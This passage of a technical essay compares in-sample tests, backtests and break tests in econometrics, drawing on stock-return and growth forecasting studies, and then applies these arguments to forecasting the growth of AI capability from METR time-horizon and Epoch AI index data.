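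Inoue and Kilian also argued that in-sample tests handle breaks better. Given enough data, a full-sample F-test will detect an effect that was present in only part of the sample, while an out-of-sample test may miss it. But the test can need a lot of data to do this. If an effect lasts for a tenth of the sample, the full-sample estimate averages only about a tenth of the effect's true size, so the t-statistic is about 0.5 when a permanent effect would have given 5. *Detecting Regimes of Predictability* (Taylor, 2019) makes this objection to full-sample tests of whether stock returns are predictable.

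Inoue and Kilian give one case in which the F-test fails no matter how long the series is. The coefficient is −*c* in the first half of the sample and +*c* in the second, so it averages zero. They call this "more of an intellectual curiosity", because the coefficient has to change sign but stay the same size, and the break has to come exactly halfway.

In a finite sample, though, the two effects need only roughly cancel for a full-sample test to usually miss them. Suppose a series averages −0.5 for 90 observations and 0.5 for the next 110, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A 5% t-test of whether the average over all 200 observations is zero will reject only about 7% of the time.

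Backtests don't necessarily reveal more than in-sample fit when a relationship changes. If its sign reverses exactly halfway through the sample, an expanding-window estimate keeps the wrong sign for the whole second half. In a large sample, the resulting losses in accuracy outweigh anything the large model gained before the break, so the small model has the lower squared error wherever the backtest starts. A short rolling window would detect the reversal.

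### Effects that have ended

A forecaster needs to know whether x will help to predict y next year, but rejecting the F-test's null hypothesis shows only that x helped at some time in the sample.

Clark and McCracken (2002) show in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that the two questions can have very different answers. The revised version is *The power of tests of predictive ability in the presence of structural breaks* (2005). They simulated series of 200 observations in which x helped to predict y for only half of the sample. Their backtest used an expanding window and forecast the last 33 observations. The table shows how often each test, at a nominal 5% level, favoured the model that included x.

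| Test | x matters only in the first 100 observations | x matters only in the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample F-test | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Squared error, F-type | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Encompassing, F-type | 34.1% | 97.1% |

The F-test gives almost the same result whether the effect is still present or ended 100 observations ago, while the squared-error test separates the two cases well. When the effect has ended, the squared-error test rejects 11.6% of the time. That is very low power for detecting whether x ever mattered, but it is close to the right answer for a forecaster, because x is useless by the time the backtest begins.

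Clark and McCracken conclude that out-of-sample tests are effective at showing whether a variable has predictive power at the end of the sample. Their effectiveness depends on when the backtest starts. In another simulation, the backtest began after 67 observations and x stopped having predictive power at observation 150. The squared-error test still favoured the model with x 86.2% of the time, even though x had been useless for the last 50 observations.

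Their theory explains why. Suppose an effect of size α lasts for the first share $\lambda_B$ of a sample of *n* observations, and an expanding-window backtest starts earlier, after a share $\lambda$. In the simplest case, where the large model adds only a constant to a forecast of zero, the sum of the loss differentials divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is roughly

$$n\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lambda_B^2 - \lambda\right)$$

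This is the same subtraction that Hansen and Timmermann found in stable samples. The first term comes from the full-sample estimate, which is diluted to $\lambda_B\alpha$, and the second comes from the evidence before the backtest. The backtest favours the large model whenever $\lambda_B^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. If the backtest starts a third of the way through the sample, it favours the large model when the effect lasted past the first 58% of the sample, even though the effect has since ended.

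Effects that began recently are hard to detect by any method. When x began to matter only at observation 175, the encompassing test on the last 33 observations detected the effect 28.6% of the time.

Clark and McCracken then used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to predict American output growth from 1954 to 2000. Until the second quarter of 1984, each additional percentage point in the gap was associated with annualized growth about 2.0 points higher in the next quarter. Afterwards the figure was 0.35, which is not significantly different from zero. The full-sample test and a backtest over 1971–85 both strongly supported the predictor, but a backtest over 1986–2000 found little or no support for it.

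Low power alone probably doesn't explain the change. When Clark and McCracken simulated a stable version of the model, the squared-error test detected the effect about 75% of the time in the first period and 80% in the second. But an ordinary in-sample test on the 1986–2000 data also failed to reject the null, so they didn't need a backtest to see that the effect had faded.

So the advantage in this example came from examining the recent data separately. An analyst can do that with a backtest, an in-sample test on a recent subsample, or a full-sample model that allows for a break. Inoue and Kilian mention Barbara Rossi's full-sample test of the joint hypothesis that x has no effect and that its coefficient never changes. In her large-sample analysis, this test has more power than rolling-window forecast tests, but it too leaves the analyst to work out the current coefficient.

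### How much old data to keep

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much of the earlier data to use. Suppose a series of twelve readings rises by 1 a period through the eighth reading and by 2 a period after that: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. The next reading will be 18. For now the series has no noise, so all the forecast errors come from the change in slope.

A straight line fitted to all twelve readings has a slope of 1.31, which was not the true rate before or after the change, and forecasts 15.9 for the thirteenth. The slope's t-statistic is very large, and the series does trend upward, but the forecast is too low by more than a full period's growth.

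The next table compares an expanding window with a rolling window of four readings.

| Forecast origin | Next reading | Expanding: slope | Expanding: forecast | Rolling: slope | Rolling: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 8 | 10 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Reading 9 | 12 | 1.07 | 10.4 | 1.30 | 11.0 |
| Reading 10 | 14 | 1.15 | 12.1 | 1.70 | 13.5 |
| Reading 11 | 16 | 1.24 | 14.0 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
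| Reading 12 | 18 | 1.31 | 15.9 | 2.00 | 18.0 |

Neither method can predict the break, so both miss reading nine by 1. After that, the rolling window recovers within three readings, while the expanding window's errors keep growing, from 1.0 to 2.1. A run of errors in the same direction is a useful warning that the relationship has changed. The full-sample line gives a similar warning, since the readings lie above it at both ends and below it in the middle.

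Noise makes short windows expensive. For independent noise with variance σ², a line fitted to *n* consecutive readings has an expected squared error one step ahead of

$$\text{bias}^2 + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac1n + \frac{3(n+1)}{n(n-1)}\right)$$

The bias is the forecast error when there is no noise. The term in brackets is 1.38 with twelve readings and 2.50 with four, so using only the last four readings when nothing has changed increases the expected squared error by 81%. The table gives the expected squared error for the thirteenth reading at three levels of noise. The last row is for a full-sample model that allows the slope to change after the eighth reading.

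| Readings used | Noise SD 0.25 | Noise SD 1 | Noise SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 22.5 |
| Last 6 | 0.23 | 1.98 | 16.9 |
| Last 8 | 1.25 | 2.76 | 15.6 |
| All 12, one slope | 4.59 | 5.88 | 16.9 |
| All 12, slope changes after reading 8 | 0.12 | 1.98 | 17.8 |

As the noise increases, the best rolling window lengthens from four readings to six and then eight, although any window longer than five includes readings from before the bend. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3, even a line fitted to all twelve readings, which ignores the bend, forecasts better than a line fitted to the last four.

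The model with a change in slope does at least as well as the best window at the two lower noise levels. It still uses the early readings, which help to estimate the level where the new trend starts. But it requires a third coefficient, and by the break-even rule for an extra coefficient, estimating it improves the forecast only if the standard deviation of the noise is below about 2.7.

These figures assume the analyst knows the date of the break. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst decided in advance to test for a break after reading eight, a 5% t-test on all twelve readings would detect the change in slope about two-thirds of the time. An analyst who tries every possible date needs a stricter threshold and will detect the change less often. Choosing the window length by its backtest results is also a search, and it has the effects on false positives that Rossi and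 Inoue measured.

### Tests for changing performance

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed two tests for unstable conditions. The first, from 2009, checks for *forecast breakdowns* by comparing a single model's forecast errors with its in-sample errors. If the model still works, the two should be about the same size after an allowance for estimated coefficients. The allowance is needed because estimation creates a gap between them even without a break, as it did for the straight line through ten readings.

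Their second test, from 2010, compares two models. The analyst averages the difference between the models' forecast losses over a moving window of dates, rather than over the whole test period, and checks whether the largest of these local averages is too large to be chance. If one model is better in the 1970s and the other in the 1990s, an overall average would hide both advantages.

Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, point out that this second test works well when relative performance changes smoothly and persistently, but may miss frequent switches back and forth. They model the loss differential directly:

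$$d_t = \mu + \theta\,\mathbf 1(S_t \le \gamma) + u_t$$

Here $S_t$ is an observable condition, such as stock-market volatility, and the indicator equals 1 when $S_t$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$. The models forecast equally well in all conditions only if μ and θ are both zero. The analyst has to search for the threshold, so the critical values account for the search.

Odendahl and colleagues applied this to forecasts of the American equity premium from 1940 to 2017. Models with economic predictors did significantly worse than a simple average when volatility was high, and in some cases slightly better when it was low. Neither the standard test of average performance nor Giacomini and Rossi's moving-window test found a difference. Diebold still recommends backtests for this kind of historical question. Answering it takes a long series, because each local average or volatility state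 must include enough forecasts.

### What new data did to published predictors

For stock-return predictors, researchers can check what happened when genuinely new data arrived.

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 company characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to future returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the lowest. They compared each portfolio's average monthly return in three periods.

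| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff used a regression to compare each portfolio with its own past and found that returns fell by 26% after the sample ended and by 58% after publication. The period between those two dates lets them separate data mining from the market's reaction. The return should fall as soon as the sample ends if the original result was luck, but mostly after publication if investors read the study and trade on it.

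McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in returns between the end of a study's sample and its publication as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and other statistical biases, because some traders probably saw working papers before publication. They attribute at least 32 percentage points of the 58% fall after publication to trading by investors who had learned of the finding. Trading volume in the affected shares also rose after publication, as did short selling of the shares that the studies had identified as overpriced.

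A general decline in such returns, perhaps because trading became cheaper, could produce the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff therefore also compared each portfolio with the average of the others in the same month. The falls were then about 31% before publication and 53% after it, so the result after publication still holds, but the 26% is not a firm bound.

Returns fell further for portfolios that had higher in-sample returns. Hansen's winner's curse predicts this, but traders may also have reduced the returns by putting more money into the strategies that looked most profitable.

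About three-quarters of the average return remained after the samples ended, whereas it should have dropped to zero if these findings had come entirely from data mining. This is fairly good support for in-sample evidence, at least for effects this strong (the average t-statistic was 3.55), but the true effect is probably smaller than the published estimate.

McLean and Pontiff's figures provide much less evidence about backtests. To show that backtests protect against false findings, a study would have to compare how predictors that passed one before publication and predictors that relied on in-sample evidence performed afterward. McLean and Pontiff did not make this comparison. A backtest also could not have predicted the fall in returns after publication, because publication itself caused much of it.

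Predictors of the market as a whole have a worse record. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after Welch and Goyal's 2008 study, along with 17 older ones, using data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of those that were still significant forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

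The loss of in-sample significance is more damaging than poor out-of-sample performance, which Cochrane's simulations showed to be weaker evidence. The extended samples include the years in which the original researchers found the effects, and the t-statistic of a real, stable effect should tend to rise as data accumulate. So the original estimates were probably too high, or the relationships changed.

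An earlier version of the results, with data to 2020, shows how differently the predictors behaved. The last column gives the percentage by which each predictor reduced the squared forecast error compared with the historical average. Coefficients can be compared only within a row.

| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Reduction in squared error |
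|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accruals (yearly) | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68% |
| Investment relative to capital (quarterly) | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Kelly and Pruitt's valuation factor (monthly) | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.21% |
| Consumption relative to wealth (quarterly) | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |

The consumption measure's coefficient is positive in one half of the sample and negative in the other, as in Inoue and Kilian's counterexample. The coefficient's sign differs between the halves in 19 of the 54 regressions that Welch and colleagues list. Many of these reversals may be due to chance, because a useless predictor's estimated sign will differ between two independent halves about half the time. Investment and the valuation factor have similar t-statistics, and both coefficients shrank by more than half, but only investment improved the forecasts.

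*How to Dominate the Historical Average* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes a method that uses a predictor only to make conservative adjustments to the historical average. With this method, many predictors improve forecasts of the equity premium, and the coefficients from earlier studies add value. However, like Campbell and Thompson's restrictions, the method came after the failures it was meant to fix, and it succeeded on data that researchers had already studied for decades.

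## What backtests can show with fifteen AI data points

Researchers who study stock returns can test a predictor on decades of monthly data, but METR's time-horizon series contained only 15 frontier AI systems by November 2025. Forecasters mostly want to know whether the trend in that series is speeding up. If time horizons double at a steady rate, their logarithms follow a straight line, so an acceleration appears as an upward bend. A bend is much harder to measure than a slope, and holding back data for a backtest makes it even harder.

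### How well fifteen points can show a bend

Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows

$$y = a + bt + ct^2 + u$$

where *t* is time in years and *u* is noise with standard deviation σ. The growth rate then changes by 2*c* every year. With *n* evenly spaced points over a span of *L* years, the standard error of the estimate of *c* is approximately

$$SE(\hat c) = \frac{\sqrt{180}\;\sigma}{L^2\sqrt n}$$

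A straight line can fit part of $t^2$, and only the remainder helps to estimate *c*. For evenly spaced dates, the mean square of that remainder is $L^4/180$, which is where the 180 comes from.

Estimating the curve on the first half of the data halves both *L* and *n*, which makes this standard error 5.7 times larger. The standard error of a straight line's slope becomes only 2.8 times larger, because it depends on *L* instead of $L^2$.

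METR's points are unevenly spaced in time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to them and listed the release dates, which run from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Only three of the 15 systems came out in the first half of that period. A backtest that split the period in the middle would start by fitting a quadratic to three points, which it can always match exactly.

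METR's straight-line fit has an R² of 0.98, which implies noise of about half a doubling given the dates in the series, so a typical system is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.4. The table shows how precisely a bend could be measured from different parts of the series with that much noise, with growth rates in doublings a year.

| Frontier systems used | Number | Years covered | Standard error of the yearly change in growth rate |
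|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 6.8 | 0.07 |
| All except GPT-2 | 14 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| The first eight | 8 | 5.6 | 0.13 |
| 2023 onwards | 12 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| The first six from 2023 onwards | 6 | 1.6 | 1.65 |

For the full set, the uneven dates raise the standard error by only about 12%, but they make the result depend heavily on the oldest systems. Leaving out GPT-2 raises the standard error by half, whereas leaving out the first of 15 evenly spaced points would raise it by about a fifth.

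Analysts have good reasons to distrust those early points. METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when it changed its tasks in 2026, partly because those models would have needed different software to run the tests. But starting the data in 2023 makes the estimate of the bend six times less precise.

Suppose the growth rate doubled, rising steadily from 1.9 doublings a year in March 2023 to 3.7 in November 2025. The average of 2.8 matches METR's doubling time of 131 days. The rate would then rise by about 0.7 each year, or 1.5 standard errors. A 5% t-test on all 12 systems would detect this acceleration only about a quarter of the time, while AIC would favor a curved trend over a straight one about 60% of the time.

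A backtest does worse because it tends to favour the straight line, although the curve is the true model and would give the better forecast of the next system. If the analyst starts from the first six systems and forecasts each later one in turn, the expected mean squared error is 0.54 for the curve and 0.47 for the line. The curve's expected error is higher because its early forecasts rely on very poor estimates of the bend.

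### Full-sample evidence of a speed-up in 2024

METR's original 2025 report said that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate. Later analyses of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) found something similar.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared a straight line with a line that bends once, choosing the best of 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best date was April 8, 2024, when growth went from about 8 points a year to 15. The bent line had a lower AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4), so both measures favoured it. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80%.

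The AIC difference of 5.2 points corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend, which is too high for such a short series. The standard small-sample correction, AICc, reduces the difference to 1.6 points and the ratio to about 2.2. *Forecasting very short time series*, a section of a forecasting textbook, recommends AICc when a series is too short to hold anything back. But even AICc counts the date of the bend as one ordinary coefficient, without allowing for the search over 5,000 dates. Resampling doesn't solve this either, because any chance pattern in the original points carries over into the resamples.

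*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the ECI, tested how often a similar search raises false alarms. The researchers simulated benchmark scores, fitted a line with one bend to the estimated abilities of frontier systems, and counted an acceleration if the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a true doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

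With a false-alarm rate that high, an alarm would raise the odds of a real acceleration by a factor of only 2.6, even if the procedure never missed one. On the real data, the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to flag cases for further study. They also extended a straight line from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But they chose that date because reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived just afterwards. Hansen and Timmermann showed that choosing the split to suit the result can make a backtest misleading.

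### Epoch AI's backtest

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful backtest of the question so far. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, which gives an AI five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

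- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other AI systems
- a line that may bend once, if BIC favours the bend
- five smooth curves that can speed up but not slow down: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

The backtest used an expanding window. Each curve started with at least four or five points and forecast all later data from each origin. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next point and for the following three, six, nine and twelve months, but chose six months as the main horizon in advance so that it couldn't pick whichever horizon gave the most striking result.

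The study also prepared the data in four ways, and the broad conclusions were the same each time. One version kept only the AI systems that set a record when they came out, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records to daily values, one of them in a way that stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

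The table shows the results, along with the number of six-month periods that fit without overlapping between the first forecast and the study's publication.

| Measure | First forecast from | Non-overlapping six-month periods | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 2 | No |

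Across the three measures that accelerated, the two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other systems, forecast best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

To judge which curves were close to the best, it removed one observation at a time (or a block of 10% of the days in the daily versions) and ranked the curves again. A curve counted as close if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 observations, one trial is more than 5% of the total, so a curve qualifies if removing just one AI system puts it ahead. Epoch AI describes this check as approximate, and the check doesn't give the probability that the original winner came first by luck.

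The three positive results are also less independent than they look. They cover many of the same AI systems, and FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the mathematics index, also feeds into the ECI. Epoch AI points out that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models directly on such tasks. On WeirdML, a straight line gave the best forecasts, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test may have missed a change in trend.

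### A split chosen after the jump

Epoch AI already knew that scores had jumped after reasoning models appeared when it divided AI systems into reasoning and other models. The held-out data had therefore influenced the choice of curves, even though the backtest estimated the coefficients without that data. In Clark's simulations, this kind of leak made false positives far more common.

The separate lines also had an advantage that no forecaster in early 2024 could have had, because choosing the right line for each hidden system requires knowing whether it is a reasoning model. Meese and Rogoff gave their exchange-rate models similar help and those models still lost, but here the method that got the help won. The help matters less at later origins, when anyone could see that most new frontier systems would be reasoning models. Any advantage over a single line must come from those later origins,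 because the reasoning line had no data before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

The timing of the speed-up also casts some doubt on the split. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, and finds several non-reasoning systems on it. The 90% interval for the ECI's bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it also ends before o1-preview. The method may partly explain these early dates, because if scores jumped in September, a line that can bend but not jump would have to steepen earlier to reach the new level. That would not explain why non-reasoning systems were already on the faster trend.

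Epoch AI accepts that the division is imperfect, because developers also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) around the same time. The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused the speedup, because generic accelerating curves also forecast well.

### Measurements that change later

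A backtest of an AI series may also rely on scores that did not exist at the forecast date. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-measured 14 systems after increasing its tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the two figures come from slightly different sets of systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

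In a curve fitted to all 15 systems, lowering the two GPT-4 scores by those amounts would raise the estimated yearly change in the growth rate by 0.09, more than one standard error. A backtest that starts in January 2024 with the revised scores therefore gives the forecaster information from 2026. Diebold made the same objection to backtests that use revised economic statistics.

The ECI is even more vulnerable to this problem because it estimates all abilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results can change old scores. The changes may be small, since the rankings hardly moved when Epoch AI added older systems to the index. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that switches the index to a Bayesian model, so the April backtest applies to an older version.

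Whether a trend bends also depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching one part of a scale can turn a straight line into a curve without changing how the AI systems rank.

Time horizons have more natural units, but a tenfold increase is not equally difficult everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are roughly equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and their estimates of underlying ability, once rescaled, almost exactly match METR's published series. But a forecaster who finds a bend on one scale should check whether it also appears on another.

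### Hiding tasks or hiding later AI systems

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves directly to METR's task results. The analysis gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, much as the ECI does with benchmarks, and ability changes with release date along one of the four curves. If ability follows a straight line, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. The quadratic accelerates, the power law can be steady or accelerate, and the fourth curve levels off.

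The four curves fitted almost equally well, with leave-one-out cross-validation scores that differed by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
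| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss warns that even these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. A fifth curve, which reached infinity at a finite date, gave an estimate of that date almost identical to the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

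The main analysis used only the 1.1 version of METR's data. After someone on METR's side replied that the full series goes back to 2019, Moss added the older results. The scores then differed by only about 3 points, although the earlier systems introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

The near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Moss's model works with results on individual tasks, so the usual leave-one-out score would hide one AI system's result on one task at a time. METR makes about a thousand runs for each system, so the model could still estimate that system's ability from the other results, whichever curve the analyst had fitted across release dates. The score would test how well the model predicts a missing task result, and it would barely separate the curves even if one were clearly better at forecasting future systems.

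Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they are testing predictions about tasks. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, hid one group at a time, and predicted how 26 AI systems would do on it from their results on the other four. Hiding whole families stops a method from predicting well merely because it was fitted to results on a very similar task. Their two new methods predicted better on all 12 measures than the baseline, which assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

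This is good evidence that the new methods estimate each system's time horizon better, since there were 228 tasks to test them on. It provides little evidence about the trend, because the same AI systems appear in both the visible and the hidden data and the methods never use release dates.

To compare growth curves, an analyst would have to hide every result from the newest AI systems and forecast them from the older ones. This reduces the number of useful observations from thousands of task runs to a handful of systems. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that cross-validation with time-ordered data is also generally biased in finite samples, even for some models that many researchers had thought exempt.

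### Backtests with more series

Researchers can get more forecast errors by backtesting several benchmarks at once. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They compared six ways of forecasting the best score from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or the main common factor in benchmark scores.

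They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group, and forecast the second. They then added the second group to the fitting data and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for frontier models, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
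|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Common factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Pimpale and colleagues guarded against some leaks of later information. When they tested the common factor on its own, for example, they calculated it only from data available at each origin and left out the benchmark they were predicting. For their actual forecasts, they chose the second-best method, release date with Elo ratings, because those figures were public for nearly all frontier models.

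The small gap between the two best methods, 0.095 and 0.082, could easily be luck. There were only three test periods, some as short as two months, and few frontier models in each. The six benchmarks are not independent tests either, because a model that does better than expected on one will often do better than expected on the others. As Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge, the results offer little evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

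*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) had far more data because it studied a different question, which was how a fixed language model's accuracy changes with the date of the test material, such as newer patents, court cases or medical papers. It tested 19 open models on 12 datasets, most of them covering at least a decade.

Benchmark scores usually average over questions from all dates. Thomas and colleagues found that using the latest year's score instead reduced the average error in predicting the next year's score by about a third. With monthly data, using the latest score reduced the error by about a fifth, and every time-series method they tried reduced it more.

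Using the latest month's score made the forecasts more accurate but did not help to pick the best model. Much of the improvement came from reducing errors that all the models shared, and these errors cancel when an analyst compares two models.

The study is strong evidence that old data can mislead, and its backtest could show this because it covered so many models, datasets and dates. The study cannot show whether frontier AI is accelerating, which depends on how new systems compare with old ones on the same tasks.

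### Which econometric arguments carry over

Inoue and Kilian's argument about lost power applies more strongly to AI series than to the economic data they had in mind. In the 12-system example above, the backtest tends to miss the bend and pick the wrong curve.

The argument about structural breaks also applies here. Progress probably changed pace in 2024, so a line fitted to all the data since 2019 may predict next year poorly, however closely it fits. Another change may be under way. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed.

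An abrupt change of that size is easier to detect than a gradual bend. Suppose the growth rate had risen from 2.8 to 5.6 doublings a year right after November 2025, and four new frontier systems had appeared over the next six months. With noise of half a doubling, a full-sample test for a break at that date would detect it about two-thirds of the time. The true chance would probably be lower, because the newest scores are the least precise. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The analyst would also have to know which date to test, and searching for it would require a stricter threshold.

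Fifteen data points are too few to rely on large-sample theory. Hansen and Timmermann's formula and the usual critical values for the Diebold–Mariano test assume many forecasts, and the formula does not hold for a calendar trend without modification. Epoch AI's longest backtest covers four separate six-month periods. If two curves were equally good, one or the other would win all four periods by chance one time in eight, so even four wins would not meet the usual 5% standard. Overlapping periods provide more forecast errors, but these are not independent because the periods share much of the same data. Using record-setting systems further complicates the analysis because a system enters the series only if it beats all the earlier ones.

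Simulation is a better guide with so few points. An analyst can generate many artificial series with no acceleration, using the real release dates and realistic noise, and run the whole procedure on each, including any search for a break. Kilian and Taylor found critical values for their exchange-rate tests in much the same way. Ho and colleagues have already run such simulations for the ECI. They could raise their threshold until only 5% of the series without an acceleration crossed it, but this would also delay the detection of a real acceleration.

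## How published AI trend forecasts fared on later data

Analysts can use simulated series to measure how often a method raises a false alarm, but not to tell whether a real trend will continue. That requires an out-of-sample test, and AI changes quickly enough that analysts can already score several forecasts published in 2025 and early 2026.

### An S-curve that fitted twelve times better

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues disputed METR's claim that time horizons grow exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to the same 15 frontier systems:

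$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date and γ is the curve's ceiling. Growth in minutes speeds up until the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling, and slows afterwards. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, so the levelling off would already have begun. Their curve had an in-sample mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

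This gap is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors are measured in minutes and the newest systems dominate the total. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes by a third adds about 2,100 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes would add only 29. The four newest systems account for more than nine-tenths of the exponential's total error. The S-curve puts GPT-4's horizon at under 20 seconds, which is too low by a factor of more than 15 but barely affects the score.

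The two curves were also fitted to minimize different losses. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve's coefficients to minimize squared error in minutes, the same measure they used for the comparison. METR fitted its line to the logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal proportional misses. Refitting the exponential to minimize squared error in minutes lowers its score from 340 to below 100. The S-curve still fits better, with a typical miss of about 5 minutes, but that precision means little because METR's confidence interval for the newest of the 15 systems runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

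A second model in the paper, which multiplies a curve for an AI's basic abilities by a curve for its reasoning abilities, has the same problem. When both curves are exponentials, METR's curve is the special case in which reasoning adds nothing, so the second model should fit at least as well. But its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because Ge and colleagues had chosen its coefficients to predict success on individual tasks.

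Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the loss functions differ, and they list in-sample evaluation as a key limitation. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but has the same aim.

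### What the S-curve predicted

The paper does not state the S-curve's ceiling, but it can be estimated from the inflection point, June 6, 2025, when the curve should be at half its ceiling. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 109 minutes, so half the ceiling should be about 100 minutes. Refitting the curve with the inflection point fixed at that date gives a ceiling of about 3.5 hours.

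The table compares the S-curve's forecasts with those of an exponential that doubles about every 200 days, fitted to the logarithms for the same 15 systems. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

| System | Date | S-curve | Exponential | METR's estimate |
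|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
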